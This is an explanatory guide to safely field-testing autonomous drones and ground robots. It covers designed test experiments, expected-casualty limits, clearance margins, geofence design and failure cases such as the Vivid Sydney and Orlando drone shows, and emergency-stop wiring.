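The U.S. Army's 2020 procedure for vehicles that may later use public roads starts with a straight run on a dry road, in clear daylight, with no obstacles. The vehicle travels at the speed that best suits its mission, which may be high. Testers must already know how the vehicle accelerates, brakes and steers, so that they do not blame the autonomous software for a weakness in the vehicle itself.

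Testers then vary the speed, weather, road, light and obstacles. The Army lists five speed bands, four kinds of weather and five light conditions, which make 100 combinations before obstacles are added. Testing each condition separately would save time but could miss dangerous combinations. A vehicle might detect a cyclist in fog at 20 miles per hour and in clear air at 40, but miss one in fog at 40.

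The Army therefore recommends a designed experiment, in which testers use statistics to choose which conditions to combine and how many runs to do. One example combines two levels of visibility, three obstacles (an adult, a cyclist and a car) and three speeds, with six runs of each combination, or 108 in total. Mannequins stand in for the people. The plan has an 80 per cent chance of revealing a 20 per cent difference in how often the vehicle detects obstacles, so a smaller difference could easily go unnoticed. Combined conditions can also be more dangerous than separate ones, so a careful team would try each alone first.

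Testers also cause failures on purpose, for instance by cutting power to a camera. There are far too many possible failures to try on a real vehicle, so the Army advises simulating most of them.

Tests with mannequins and cylinders cannot show how the public will behave. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes taking three service robots, including an outdoor park cleaner, from controlled conditions to public operation between 2023 and 2025. The project's safety experts had to adapt industrial tests because these assume healthy adult workers who know the risks. A child in a park may not understand what the robot is about to do, and an elderly person may be unable to get out of its way.

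### A trial day

Suppose a university team's two-kilogram drone has landed on a marker in still air, and the team now wants to test it in light wind over a crop field. The steps below largely follow Jiang and colleagues' advice, but the roles, times and limits are invented.

At eight o'clock the test director reads out the test card. For example, a student team's card in Carnegie Mellon University's *Test Plan* lists the objective, equipment, software modules, people, location and procedure. The director names a safety pilot, an observer to watch the field and the sky, and an engineer to watch the data from the drone. Any of them may stop a run. They rehearse what each will do if the drone flies away.

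The engineer then checks the battery, propellers, sensors and software version, and looks for other transmitters on the drone's frequencies. The drone sits on the ground for a few minutes while the engineer watches whether its reported position wanders. This wait is worthwhile because the receiver's figures for satellite geometry do not capture every error. Schroder and colleagues' drone drifted even though those figures stayed between 2 and 8.

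Every morning before the first flight, the team removes the propellers, starts the motors and stops them with the emergency switch, because a changed setting can disable a switch that worked the day before. The pilot also checks that manual control works.

The director now asks each person for a "go" or "no-go", and a single "no-go" delays the flight. The answers depend on limits the team wrote down in advance.

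| Condition | Needed for a "go" | Ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Below 5 metres per second | A gust above 8 metres per second |
| Position | Wanders less than 1 metre on the ground | More than 2 metres off the planned path |
| Radio | Both links steady across the field | Either link lost for 2 seconds |
| People | Field empty | Anyone enters the cleared area |
| Battery | Full | Below 30 per cent |

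Written limits matter most late in the day, when the team has waited hours for the right wind and badly wants to fly. The team aborts a run if the drone misbehaves or a walker enters the field. If the drone misbehaved, the team doesn't fly again until somebody can explain why.

The drone repeats the previous day's takeoff and hover before it tries to land. The onboard computer logs sensor readings, commands and motor responses. Norris and Patterson also recommend measuring satellite reception quality with a separate instrument and noting anything unusual, such as an animal or a stranger on the course.

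At the debrief, the team compares the logs with the targets on the card. A flight that ended on the marker but broke the height limit still counts as a problem. The director then decides whether the next day's trial will repeat the same conditions or add something new.

### After a software change

In regression testing, the team repeats tests the robot has already passed to check that a software change has not broken something else. The U.S. Army requires clear records of these repeat tests throughout a programme.

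Teams can do part of this work without moving the robot, by feeding recorded sensor data and commands from earlier flights into the new software and comparing the results. This kind of replay works well for checking whether a drone still recognises a marker, but less well for checking how it steers. If the new software steers the drone left where the old software steered it right, the recording contains no pictures from the new path, so the team needs a full simulation.

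Outdoor tests take much longer. At ten minutes a run, the Army's 108-run example would take 18 hours to answer one question about one manoeuvre. A team that updates its software weekly would spend about half of each working week on the test, and a team that updates daily could not finish before the next update. Mobility Engineering's *Using Standardized Test Methods to Develop Unmanned Ground Vehicles* notes that researchers cannot stop to test after every software tweak, even when testing would help them understand the robot better.

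Teams have to choose which tests to repeat after a change. If the landing routine has changed, a team might repeat the stop test, a hover and a set of landings, perhaps on the safety line again. The choice is harder when engineers have retrained a neural network, because its responses can change in situations unrelated to the reason for the retraining. One compromise is to run every test in simulation overnight, repeat a short set of outdoor runs for each version, and hold back further updates until a block of trials is complete. Even then, an update that slightly slows the path planner could pass every test on a desktop computer and still make the drone react too late in the air.

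## How large an area must be cleared?

The cleared area must extend as far as the robot, or anything it throws or drops, could travel after a failure. If the team cannot clear that much ground, it can try to show that the few people there are very unlikely to be hurt. For test drones, the Range Commanders Council accepts either approach.

The first approach, containment, keeps the hazard inside an area with no unprotected people. The team must know that the ground is empty and the drone cannot leave it, but need not know how often the drone crashes. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Air Vehicles Rationale and Methodology Supplement* (2001) describes containment as the typical choice for flight tests and for vehicles with unpredictable failure rates. Range staff fence the ground, patrol it or watch it by video. They also check whether the drone can fly far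 enough to reach the edge, and whether a lost radio link or a stuck control surface could take it there. If so, they may require a flight termination system, onboard equipment that ends the flight on command or automatically.

### Calculating expected casualties

The second approach uses expected casualties, the average number of people whom the flight is likely to hurt seriously or kill. The Range Commanders Council sets the limit for test drones at less than one casualty in a million flight hours. The basic calculation is:

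expected casualties per hour = crashes per hour × people per square metre × area struck in square metres × chance that a person struck is seriously hurt

Suppose a drone crashes once in 100 hours (0.01 per hour) over farmland with 10 people per square kilometre, or 0.00001 per square metre. Each crash hits an area of 10 square metres and is certain to seriously hurt anyone in it. The expected casualty rate is 0.01 × 0.00001 × 10 × 1 = 0.000001 per hour, or one casualty in a million hours, which is at the limit.

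Over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, the same drone would exceed the limit by a factor of 100. To meet the limit of one in a million, its crash rate would have to fall to 0.0001 per hour, or one crash in 10,000 hours. That is more than a year of continuous flight, so moving the test is usually much easier than proving an experimental drone reliable enough.

Other standards use similar numbers with different units.

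| Standard | What it covers | Limit for the public | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range Commanders Council, 2018 | Test drones | Less than 1 casualty | Million flight hours |
| Range Commanders Council, 2023 | Rockets, missiles and artillery | For any one person, a 1-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty | Mission |
| Range Commanders Council, 2023 | Rockets, missiles and artillery | For everyone together, 0.0001 expected casualties | Mission |
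| Range Commanders Council, 2023 | Rockets, missiles and artillery | For everyone together, 0.003 expected casualties | Year |
| SORA 2.5, the European drone risk assessment | Drones outside the lowest-risk category | Fewer than 1 death | Million flight hours |

The Range Commanders Council excludes drones from its 2023 standard and refers ranges to the 2018 criteria, so a range should not use the 2023 per-mission limits to approve a drone flight. Those limits are also much looser for short flights. A drone that flies for two hours at its hourly limit has 0.000002 expected casualties, while a missile launch is allowed up to 0.0001, even if it lasts only ten minutes. The 2023 limit for people essential to the mission is higher still, at 0.0003 expected casualties per mission for the whole group.

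The drone limit is based on the record of crewed aircraft. According to the Range Commanders Council, US naval aircraft killed an average of 1.8 people on the ground per million flight hours between 1980 and 1998, and a rate of one per million was roughly consistent with the military and civil records. But the naval figure includes people working close to aircraft, such as the victims of a 1981 carrier-deck accident, who faced more danger than someone in a field under a flight path. In 2001, the council also counted only deaths. It now counts serious injuries too, so the limit is stricter although the number is the same.

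### How reliable are the inputs?

For a new drone, the crash rate is usually the least certain input. According to the Range Commanders Council, a drone that has flown for 10 hours without a failure could still have a rate as high as 0.3 per hour, at 95 per cent confidence. That figure falls to 0.03 after 100 hours and 0.01 after 300 hours. A team would therefore need about 300 hours without a failure to support the rate in the farmland example. After 10 hours, a cautious team would have to use 0.3, which puts the same flight at thirty times the limit. To meet the limit, the team could fly only where there was less than one person per three square kilometres.

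Even these figures assume that the aircraft and its conditions stay the same, and the council warns that this may not be true in early test flights. Developers change the software, and testers deliberately make the flights harder. A team can use the record of a similar aircraft, but the council would accept this only if the two are closely related, such as variants of the same model. If a team instead picks a rate because it seems plausible, it can get almost any answer it wants.

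The safest course is to assume a worst-case crash rate, such as one crash per flight hour. If each crash strikes 10 square metres, the flight meets the limit only over ground with fewer than one person per 10 square kilometres. If the flight meets the limit on that assumption, testers don't need to justify a lower crash rate.

Population figures can mislead as well. A census may be ten years old, and a beach that is empty in March may be crowded in July. Averages also hide places where people gather. A flight that spends 59 minutes over empty desert and one minute over a village with 600 people per square kilometre averages 10 people per square kilometre, the same as the farmland flight. But during the minute over the village, the risk is sixty times the limit. The Range Commanders Council therefore wants routes to avoid towns, schools, hospitals and stadiums, especially during take-off,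 landing and unusual manoeuvres. The current version of SORA, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), avoids the averaging problem by requiring the operator to score the whole flight by the most densely populated part of the area at risk.

A drone may be able to hit fewer people than an area contains, because most of them are indoors. EASA cites a review which found that people generally spend at most 10 per cent of their time outside, and it expects most drones under 25 kilograms not to break through a building. Counting only the people outdoors could cut the calculated risk tenfold. But that average does not apply to a park on a sunny Sunday or a field at harvest, and EASA gives no credit for shelter when a drone flies over outdoor crowds or places without buildings.

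The area struck depends on how the drone comes down. The Range Commanders Council takes the drone's length and width and adds one foot (30 centimetres) on every side to allow for the size of a person. An aircraft 2 metres long with a 3-metre wingspan that drops flat strikes about 9 square metres. If it glides in, the area also includes the ground it passes over while descending the last six feet (1.8 metres) and while sliding. In a hypothetical case where it glides 10 metres forward for each metre down and then slides 20 metres, the same aircraft sweeps almost 150 square metres, and the expected casualties rise about sixteenfold. EASA offers a separate model for steep impacts, which are typical of multirotors (drones with several rotors).

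The Range Commanders Council acknowledges that the calculated risk of a rocket launch can be uncertain by several orders of magnitude. It allows a range to skip a detailed study of the uncertainty only if the estimated risk is below a third of the risk limit. A drone team could sensibly adopt the same margin, but a factor of three gives little protection when the crash rate could be wrong by a factor of thirty.

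### How far a failing drone travels

If a multirotor's motors stop, it keeps moving forward as it falls. Ignoring air resistance, the horizontal distance is:

distance = speed × √(2 × height / g)

*g* is acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. A drone flying at 15 metres per second at a height of 100 metres falls for about 4.5 seconds and lands 68 metres ahead. A margin of 68 metres would still be too small for several reasons.

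- Wind: if the drone's speed is 15 metres per second through the air and it has a 5-metre-per-second tailwind, it moves over the ground at 20 metres per second and lands about 90 metres ahead.
- Reaction time: if the pilot takes one second to cut the motors, the drone travels another 20 metres, making 110 in total.
- Powered runaway: if the motors keep running for ten seconds before anyone can stop them, the drone covers 200 metres before it starts to fall. With 15 minutes of battery left and no working means of stopping it, it could fly 18 kilometres.

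Air resistance slows the drone's forward movement, but it also lengthens the fall, which gives the wind more time to carry a light drone sideways. A parachute makes this drift much larger. If the parachute takes one second to open and then lowers the drone at 5 metres per second, the same wind carries it 100 metres on the way down, and it lands about 115 metres from where the pilot triggered the parachute. The parachute softens the landing, but the team has to clear a larger area.

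No practical margin can contain a drone that flies out of control under power, so the team needs a dependable way to end the flight. The cleared area then only has to cover the distance the drone travels before and after the stop is triggered.

### The ground risk buffer

SORA divides the flight area into zones. The drone normally stays inside the flight geography. The contingency volume lies around and above the flight geography, and there the pilot or software should turn the drone back or land it. The ground risk buffer is the strip of ground outside the contingency volume where the drone should come down if control is lost.

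In EASA's sample calculation for a multirotor, the width of the contingency volume includes 3 metres for satellite positioning error, 3 metres for imperfect position holding and 1 metre for map error. It also includes the distance the drone travels in the one second the pilot takes to react, and the distance it needs to stop. The simplest ground risk buffer follows a 1:1 rule, under which its width equals the height of the top of the contingency volume plus half the drone's width. For multirotors and helicopters, EASA also allows a ballistic calculation, which uses the fall formula above and adds half the drone's width.

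For a multirotor one metre across, flying at 15 metres per second and up to 100 metres high, these methods give the following margins. The SORA methods assume the drone falls from 123 metres because it may climb before anyone stops it.

| Method | Contingency volume | Ground risk buffer | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall distance only | None | 68 m | 68 m |
| SORA, ballistic | 33.5 m | 75.6 m | 109 m |
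| SORA, 1:1 rule | 33.5 m | 123.5 m | 157 m |

The ballistic formula has no separate term for wind. With the 5-metre-per-second tailwind, the drone would land about 101 metres beyond the edge of the contingency volume, outside the ballistic buffer but inside the 1:1 buffer. According to EASA (2023), an operator who wants a buffer other than 1:1 must base it on an analysis of malfunctions and failures.

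If the drone flies over a square 200 metres on each side, or 4 hectares, a margin of 157 metres all round brings the total area to about 26 hectares. A team with a fixed plot can work inwards from the boundary to see how much room is left for the flight. In a field 300 metres wide, the two margins alone would take up 314 metres, leaving no room. Flying lower and slower is often the cheapest way to make a small site usable. If the drone flies no higher than 30 metres and no faster than 5 metres per second, each margin shrinks to about 50 metres, which leaves a strip about 200 metres wide.

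Fixed-wing drones may need far more room. EASA gives the example of one that travels 20 metres forward for every metre it descends. If the flight termination system stops only the motor at a height of about 150 metres, the drone can glide for almost 3 kilometres. If the system also sets the control surfaces so that the drone cannot glide, the buffer shrinks to 151 metres.

EASA also considers the ground beyond the buffer that an out-of-control drone might reach, which extends 5 kilometres in one of its examples. If more people live there, the operator may need stronger evidence that the drone will stay inside its area. A crowd within one kilometre of the flight volume can also raise that requirement.

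SORA 2.5 has been in force since September 2025. Finland's transport agency has accepted only this version for new applications since 31 March 2026 (Traficom, 2026). Britain uses its own version, and the Civil Aviation Authority adopted revised guidance for it in Decision No. 60 (CAA, 2026).

### Ground vehicles

A ground vehicle needs clear space to roll to a stop. Suppose the two-tonne driverless utility vehicle is travelling at 20 kilometres per hour on wet grass, where its brakes slow it by 3 metres per second every second. If the safety operator takes one second to react, the vehicle travels about 11 metres before stopping.

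Now suppose the vehicle is on a firm, level track and its brakes fail. The emergency stop cuts the motor, but only friction in the wheels and tyres slows the vehicle, perhaps by 0.15 metres per second every second. It rolls for about 110 metres, including the distance covered during the reaction time. On a downhill slope of 1 in 20, gravity is stronger than friction, so the vehicle speeds up. After 100 metres it is moving at about 36 kilometres per hour, with more than three times its initial kinetic energy. In either case, a cleared strip based on normal braking would be far too short.

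For this reason, the layout of the course matters as much as its size. The team can run the vehicle on level ground or uphill towards the boundary, keep people away from the low end, and put a barrier there to stop the vehicle. An earth bank, a deep ditch or a row of heavy concrete blocks can work if it is designed for the vehicle's weight and the highest speed it could reach after a failure, which may be well above the planned test speed. Free-standing blocks can slide when hit, so nobody should stand directly behind them. A small robot may also pass under a rail that would stop a car.

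Tape, cones and light fences show people where not to go, but they won't stop a two-tonne vehicle. Where there is no solid barrier, people need enough standoff (distance from the vehicle) to allow for a runaway and for anything it might throw. A robotic mower may need more room for flying stones than for stopping.

Access control keeps the area empty during the run. Teams typically lock the gates, search the course, post a lookout on each track and path, and keep a list of everyone inside. The director starts the run only after every lookout reports that the ground is clear, and stops it if anyone enters. Lookouts need a direct radio link to the person holding the emergency stop, because a message relayed through two other people may arrive too late. If the team has no right to close a public footpath, it has to move the course or pause whenever a walker approaches.

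EASA makes drone operators fully responsible for keeping uninvolved people out of a controlled ground area, and the authority may ask how they will do it. It is also worth asking who is responsible for keeping people away from a ground robot on private land, and how they will do it.

### Clearing the air

Drone tests need clear airspace as well as clear ground, to protect passing aircraft such as helicopters. On American ranges, a drone can have exclusive use of a block of restricted airspace, where only aircraft taking part in the test may fly. The Range Commanders Council expects air traffic control or a military radar unit to be able to follow the drone and contact its operators quickly. If a range cannot monitor the airspace adequately, it may rely on scheduling or standard local procedures. This is a weaker safeguard, because a schedule keeps out only pilots who know about it and gives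 the range no way to detect a lost aircraft.

The British military regulation *RA 2320* generally requires a remotely piloted aircraft to use segregated airspace if it flies out of sight without an approved system for detecting and avoiding other aircraft. It may also use some controlled airspace with the air traffic service's informed consent. The segregated block has fixed boundaries, heights and times, and the military publishes a warning to other pilots, even when the block lies inside an existing danger area. Somebody must watch for intruders and be able to talk to the remote pilot, who needs a way to move the aircraft clear or end its flight at once. The authority that controls the danger area must also approve the operation.

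The airspace also needs a margin. The Range Commanders Council noted that a crewed aircraft may take as long as 30 seconds to act on an instruction from air traffic control, and that the delay could be longer for a drone. In 30 seconds, a light aircraft flying at 50 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres, and a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 450 metres. If they are heading towards each other, a controller who notices the problem when they are less than 2 kilometres apart may be too late.

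The council also wants ranges to plan for an intruder, a drone that leaves its block of airspace, and a drone that neither the operator nor air traffic control can locate. A university team flying under the ordinary small-drone rules usually has no airspace of its own, so it depends on staying low, having an observer watch and listen for other aircraft, and landing early when one approaches.

### Fire and other hazards

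The Range Commanders Council's casualty formula covers people the drone hits but has no term for fire, although the Council tells reviewers to ask whether a crash could start one. A damaged lithium battery can ignite dry grass, and the fire may spread well beyond the cleared area.

For a rough calculation with invented figures, suppose that one in 50 of the farmland drone's crashes starts a fire that burns 10 hectares, an area with one person in it on average. If that person has a 1 in 100 chance of serious harm, then at 0.01 crashes per hour, fire adds 0.01 × 0.02 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.000002 casualties per hour. That is twice the risk from the impact itself, which had already seemed to put the flight right at the limit. Clearing more ground would not help much, but waiting for rain, cutting the grass short and keeping firefighting equipment nearby might.

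EASA also excludes environmental damage, harm to critical infrastructure and the extra dangers of hazardous cargo from the SORA calculation, leaving them to separate assessments. The Range Commanders Council's 2023 standard for rockets and missiles is broader and covers explosions, flammable debris, toxic substances, radiation and the indirect harm from damaged infrastructure, such as a long power cut in a city. A team testing a drone with a large battery, a fuel tank or a chemical sprayer could use that list to check for hazards that its own casualty figure omits.

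## How does a geofence work, and when does it fail?

A geofence is meant to keep the robot inside the cleared area, which protects people only if the robot stays there. The team enters the boundary as a list of coordinates. Several times a second, software compares the robot's estimated position with that boundary, and it triggers a response when the robot gets too close. Geofences usually fail because the estimated position or the coordinates are wrong, or because the robot cannot carry out the response. The geometry is simple and rarely causes a failure.

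### From position to response

The software estimates the robot's position, usually from satellite signals combined with motion sensors, then tests whether that position lies inside the boundary. For a circle, it only has to compare the robot's distance from the centre with the radius, but a circle fits most fields badly. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) describes the usual test for a polygon, called ray casting. The software draws an imaginary line outwards from the robot and counts how many edges it crosses. An odd number means the robot is inside. In a square field, for example, the line crosses one edge if the robot is inside and none or two if it is outside.

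This test can miss a brief excursion. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second and reads its position five times a second moves 3 metres between readings, so it could cut across a corner unnoticed. The monitor in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) therefore draws a line between the last two positions and checks whether it crosses an edge of the fence. It also raises an alarm if the measured speed jumps suddenly or the satellite correction data are too old, since either may mean the position is unreliable.

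A useful geofence also has to act before the robot reaches the boundary. The monitor in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) has thresholds for distance to the fence, set at 3, and time to reach it, set at 5 (presumably metres and seconds). A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 75 metres in five seconds, so the time threshold warns it early. The distance threshold detects a robot moving slowly along the edge.

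### Nested boundaries and height limits

Many geofences have several boundaries, with a stronger response at each. NASA's Safeguard, an experimental unit that a drone carries in addition to its autopilot, has three. A drone flying outward first reaches the warning boundary, where the autopilot gets a chance to turn back. It then reaches the terminate boundary, where Safeguard ends the flight. The hard boundary, farthest out, is the true limit. According to NASA's *Crashing into Safe Autonomous Flight*, Safeguard can prompt a drone to stop and find another route, make it land, or cut its power as a last resort.

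In *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues set the distance between the terminate and hard boundaries equal to the farthest the drone could travel after termination. They multiply that distance by a number greater than 1 to place the warning boundary. The terminate and warning boundaries move inwards as the drone speeds up, so a drone flying at 6 metres per second gets its warning farther from the edge than one flying at 2.

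The team has to know what a geofence's height limit is measured from. Many autopilots use the take-off point. If a drone takes off from a hilltop, climbs 30 metres and flies level over a valley floor 40 metres below the hilltop, it is 70 metres above the ground while its autopilot still reports 30. If it then fell while flying at 5 metres per second, it would land 19 metres ahead, compared with 12 metres for a fall from 30 metres, ignoring air resistance.

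### How far inside the limit should the line be?

For a robot that can brake, the software line needs this set-back from the true limit:

set-back = position error + speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

The delay includes the time between position readings, the calculation time and the time the brakes or motors take to begin responding. The examples below assume a position error of 2 metres and a delay of half a second.

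| Robot | Position error | Travel during delay | Braking distance | Set-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle at 10 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² | 2 m | 5 m | 12.5 m | 19.5 m |
| Multirotor at 15 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² | 2 m | 7.5 m | 37.5 m | 47 m |
| Same multirotor at 7.5 m/s | 2 m | 3.8 m | 9.4 m | 15 m |

Halving the multirotor's speed cuts the set-back by about two thirds, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The braking rate matters almost as much. EASA's sample calculation for a multirotor at the same 15 metres per second implies a braking rate of about 9.8 metres per second squared, which would stop the drone in 11.5 metres instead of 37.5. A team should therefore measure how quickly its own robot stops, with the payload and on the surface it will use. The set-back should allow for the largest position error the team expects, because allowing only for the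 average error would leave the line too far out much of the time.

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its set-back depends on how tightly it can turn. The radius of a level turn is speed² / (*g* × tan of the bank angle). At 20 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is about 71 metres. For an aircraft flying straight at the fence, this radius replaces the braking distance, so the set-back is about 83 metres with the same position error and delay. A 5-metre-per-second tailwind carries the aircraft roughly 30 metres farther during the turn. To reverse direction, it also needs at least 142 metres of width, so a long, narrow field may be unusable even with a large set-back at each end.

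The braking formula applies only if the robot responds to the command to stop. If it doesn't, its motors are cut at the terminate line, so that line must be set back far enough to cover the horizontal distance a drone travels as it falls. For a drone at 5 metres per second and 30 metres up, NASA calculated this distance as 12.4 metres without wind or drag, and added a 10-metre buffer for wind. The warning line has to be farther in, so that the drone can stop before it reaches the terminate line. With the multirotor's braking rate from the table, stopping from 5 metres per second takes almost 9 metres including position error and delay, which puts the warning line about 31 metres from the true limit.

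### A geofence inside the autopilot, and one outside it

Geofences on commercial drones typically run on the same processor and operating system as the autopilot, and use the same satellite receiver. This adds no weight and works well when the fault is a pilot's mistake or a badly planned route. But the autopilot and geofence can fail together. If the receiver reports a false position, for example, both rely on it, and the drone can leave the permitted area without triggering the geofence.

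Safeguard runs separately from the autopilot and does much less, which makes it easier to check. Young and colleagues verified its boundary calculations mathematically and used two different methods to test whether the drone was inside the polygon. They also added a network of small ground transmitters that provides positioning without GPS. The warning signal goes to the autopilot, while the terminate signal goes to a separate mechanism that can, for example, release a parachute or disconnect the motors. An independent unit also needs dependable power, because if a dip in voltage restarts the geofence while the motors keep running, the drone could cross the boundary undetected during the restart.

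In one series of flights, Young and colleagues repeatedly flew a drone across the boundary with Safeguard disconnected from the drone's controls. The unit gave no false alarms and missed no crossings. In another test, an eight-rotor drone flew along a road at 8 metres per second towards a no-fly zone over a junction. Safeguard's warning made the drone back away three times. The team then simulated an autopilot that ignored the warning, and the terminate signal made the drone land before it reached the zone. Landing the drone avoided damaging it, but the test didn't show where a drone would fall if its motors stopped.

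*Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes tests that cut power to a drone's motors. NASA was preparing a competition in which small companies would fly their own drones with Safeguard aboard, and it built a device that severs the motors' power cable with a small explosive cutter. Before cutting motor power, the team flew six flights in which the terminate signal only switched on a light and two in which it cut a wire that was not connected to the motors. The campaign had 48 flights totaling about four hours in the air, and two of them ended with a real power cut.

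One of those power cuts followed an unplanned fault. The drone was supposed to search a small area and then fly towards the south-western boundary. When the operator switched it from manual to automatic flight, it climbed unexpectedly, and its failsafe began a landing without holding position. An 8-knot wind carried it west towards the boundary. The safety pilot tried to regain control, but Safeguard cut the power first, and the drone came down inside the limit. This is better evidence than a planned demonstration because the team had arranged neither the fault nor the direction of travel.

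The other drone flew at the boundary as planned, lost power and landed in a net 15 metres farther on. That was about 3 metres beyond where a simple fall calculation put it, and the drone that had drifted west landed about 6 metres beyond its calculated point. From these two falls the team estimated that a drone falling from 30 metres travels an extra 0.57 metres for each knot of wind, and chose the 10-metre buffer to cover winds of up to 15 knots. Two falls are weak evidence for such a figure, although a separate simulation that varied drag and wind also supported about 10 metres.

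### Wrong positions

Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. Spoofing is more dangerous for a geofence because the receiver can keep reporting a position that looks normal. In 2012 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys demonstrated spoofing on a hovering helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range. False GPS signals made the drone appear to be rising, so the autopilot descended to correct the error, and a safety pilot had to intervene to prevent a crash.

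In the 2020 tests, Safeguard compared two GPS sources and ended the flight if either failed or if their positions differed too much. This protects against a broken receiver, but jamming could make Safeguard bring down a healthy drone. A spoofer that shifted both positions by the same amount would not trigger this check. Detecting this kind of spoofing requires a position from something other than satellites, such as the ground transmitters in the earlier tests, a camera or a range's own radar. The Range Commanders Council also wants ranges to confirm that their radio monitoring can detect interference that might affect a flight.

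Reflections cause smaller errors that are much more common. A signal that bounces off a wall takes a longer path to the receiver, and the extra distance shifts the calculated position. Trees weaken or block signals. Young and colleagues flew close to buildings to produce these conditions. The robot can also obstruct the antenna. When Geuther and colleagues moved Safeguard's antennas from a lower tray to the top of the drone, they reported that position error fell by 500 per cent, which presumably means it had been five or six times as large. A team that measured its set-back with the antenna in one position and flew with it in another could have the set-back wrong by many metres.

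On 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones came down during a public light show over Cockle Bay at the Vivid Sydney festival. In SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*, the operator, SkyMagic, blamed an unforeseen "change in the radio frequency" that made the drones' positions less accurate. The company said some drones made fail-safe landings, while those that reached the geofence shut down and fell into the water. Nobody reported an injury. SkyMagic had not encountered the problem in testing, rehearsal or the checks just before take-off.

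On this account, the geofence worked as designed by making drones that might have escaped fall instead, and SkyMagic said that no drone had left the safety boundary. But *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (Cove) reports that six drones landed on boardwalks and a bridge, where a shutdown is safe only if the organisers have kept people away. A drone with inaccurate position data may also shut down in the wrong place, so the locations of the wreckage are better evidence of containment than the drones' own logs. Australia's transport safety bureau, the ATSB (2026), expected to finish its investigation in the last quarter of the year. Until it publishes its findings, the explanation of the cause comes mainly from the operator.

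### Wrong boundaries

A geofence can fail because its boundary is in the wrong place, even if the robot's position is known perfectly. At a drone show in Orlando in December 2024, a drone hit a child in the face and chest and seriously injured them, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control* reports that investigators found the drones never received a file containing their final flight data, and that the position of the whole show was rotated by 7 degrees, which put the hard geofence too close to the crowd. A rotation of 7 degrees moves a point 100 metres from the pivot by about 12 metres. The drones were also crashing into one another, so a correctly placed geofence might not have prevented the injury.

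An error of one in the third decimal place of a latitude moves a corner of the geofence by about 111 metres. Coordinates also depend on a datum, the model of the Earth they refer to. In Britain, the same latitude and longitude can mark points roughly 100 metres apart, depending on whether they use the older national datum or the one satellite receivers use.

A second, independent geofence does not protect against errors in the boundary coordinates if the team loads the same file into both. Young and colleagues borrowed data standards from commercial aviation, which require evidence that coordinates are accurate, up to date, traceable to their origin and free of corruption. A small team can catch most large errors by carrying the robot's receiver to each corner of the field and comparing its reading with the file.

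### Wind and the way home

Sometimes the geofence detects the boundary correctly but the robot cannot respond. A drone with a top airspeed of 12 metres per second, facing a wind of 15 metres per second, moves backwards at at least 3 metres per second whatever its software commands.

In July 2023, an operator in Melbourne launched 500 drones for a light show in wind that exceeded the drones' published limit. ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) attributes the collisions and technical errors that followed to the wind. The operator lost 427 drones, and the ATSB's final report also notes that multiple drones crossed the geofence. The control computer had displayed the wind speed, but the pilot did not know that it could, and the software had no alarm for excessive wind. A wind check before launch would have helped more than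 any response at the boundary. Young and colleagues suggested a rule for Safeguard that would prevent a drone from taking off when the wind exceeds a set speed.

Turning back can also be hazardous. If a field is L-shaped, the straight line home from one end may pass outside the boundary and over a farmhouse in the corner. Many autopilots climb to a preset height before they return, which may break the height limit. The Range Commanders Council therefore wants evidence that a "fly home" routine stays within both the boundary and the height limits. Outside the military's reserved airspace, the routine must also not increase the danger to other aircraft or to people on the ground. Teams should test it from the worst corner of the area as well as from directly in front of the pilot. A ground vehicle that stops instead of returning avoids most of these problems, but it may block a road.

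### Harm inside the boundary

A geofence limits where the robot can be, but not what it does there. The two-tonne driverless utility vehicle could run over its own safety operator in the middle of the field without triggering the geofence. A drone could drop its battery on an observer, and a spraying aircraft could stay inside the fence while its chemicals drift over it.

Extra polygons can deal with some of these dangers. In NASA's tests, stay-out zones covered the buildings and road junctions along the route. This works for fixed hazards that have been mapped beforehand. A walker who climbs the gate is neither fixed nor mapped, so the robot or a person has to notice the walker and respond according to where the walker is. Ancel et al. (2024) describe flight tests that combined an independent monitor with a risk assessment updated during the flight, which allows a response to danger as well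 as to location. Such an assessment still requires data on where people are, which coordinates loaded before take-off cannot provide.

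## How do testers stop a robot that misbehaves?

A ground robot stops when its motor loses power and its brakes come on. An aircraft has to keep flying, land or fall, so the team must choose how to end the flight. For either kind, testers want at least one way to stop it that still works if the robot's computers fail.

The U.S. Army's 2008 procedure calls for two emergency stops because unmanned ground vehicles had often moved without a command. One is part of the normal control system, and the other is a separately powered backup that shares nothing with the onboard computers or the operator's control unit. Both the operator and an independent observer should be able to trigger the backup, because the operator may be looking at a frozen video picture and not know that the vehicle is moving. Medium and large vehicles should also carry a strobe light that shows when they are under remote or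 autonomous control, and an alarm that sounds as they begin to move.

### From the button to the wheels

On the two-tonne driverless utility vehicle, the backup stop might work like this.

1. The observer's handset sends a coded "run" message ten times a second.
2. A receiver on the vehicle, with its own battery, keeps a relay closed as long as the messages arrive.
3. The closed relay powers the motor's main switch and a magnet that holds the brakes off against strong springs.
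4. When the observer presses the button, the handset stops sending. The relay opens, the motor loses power and the springs apply the brakes.

If the vehicle is designed to stop whenever it loses the handset's signal, a flat battery, a broken wire or a hill that blocks the signal will stop it, just as pressing the button would. If the handset instead sent a "stop" message only when somebody pressed the button, the vehicle would keep driving after any of those faults, and the team might not discover the problem until they needed to stop it. The vehicle should also stay stopped when the signal returns, until a person resets it.

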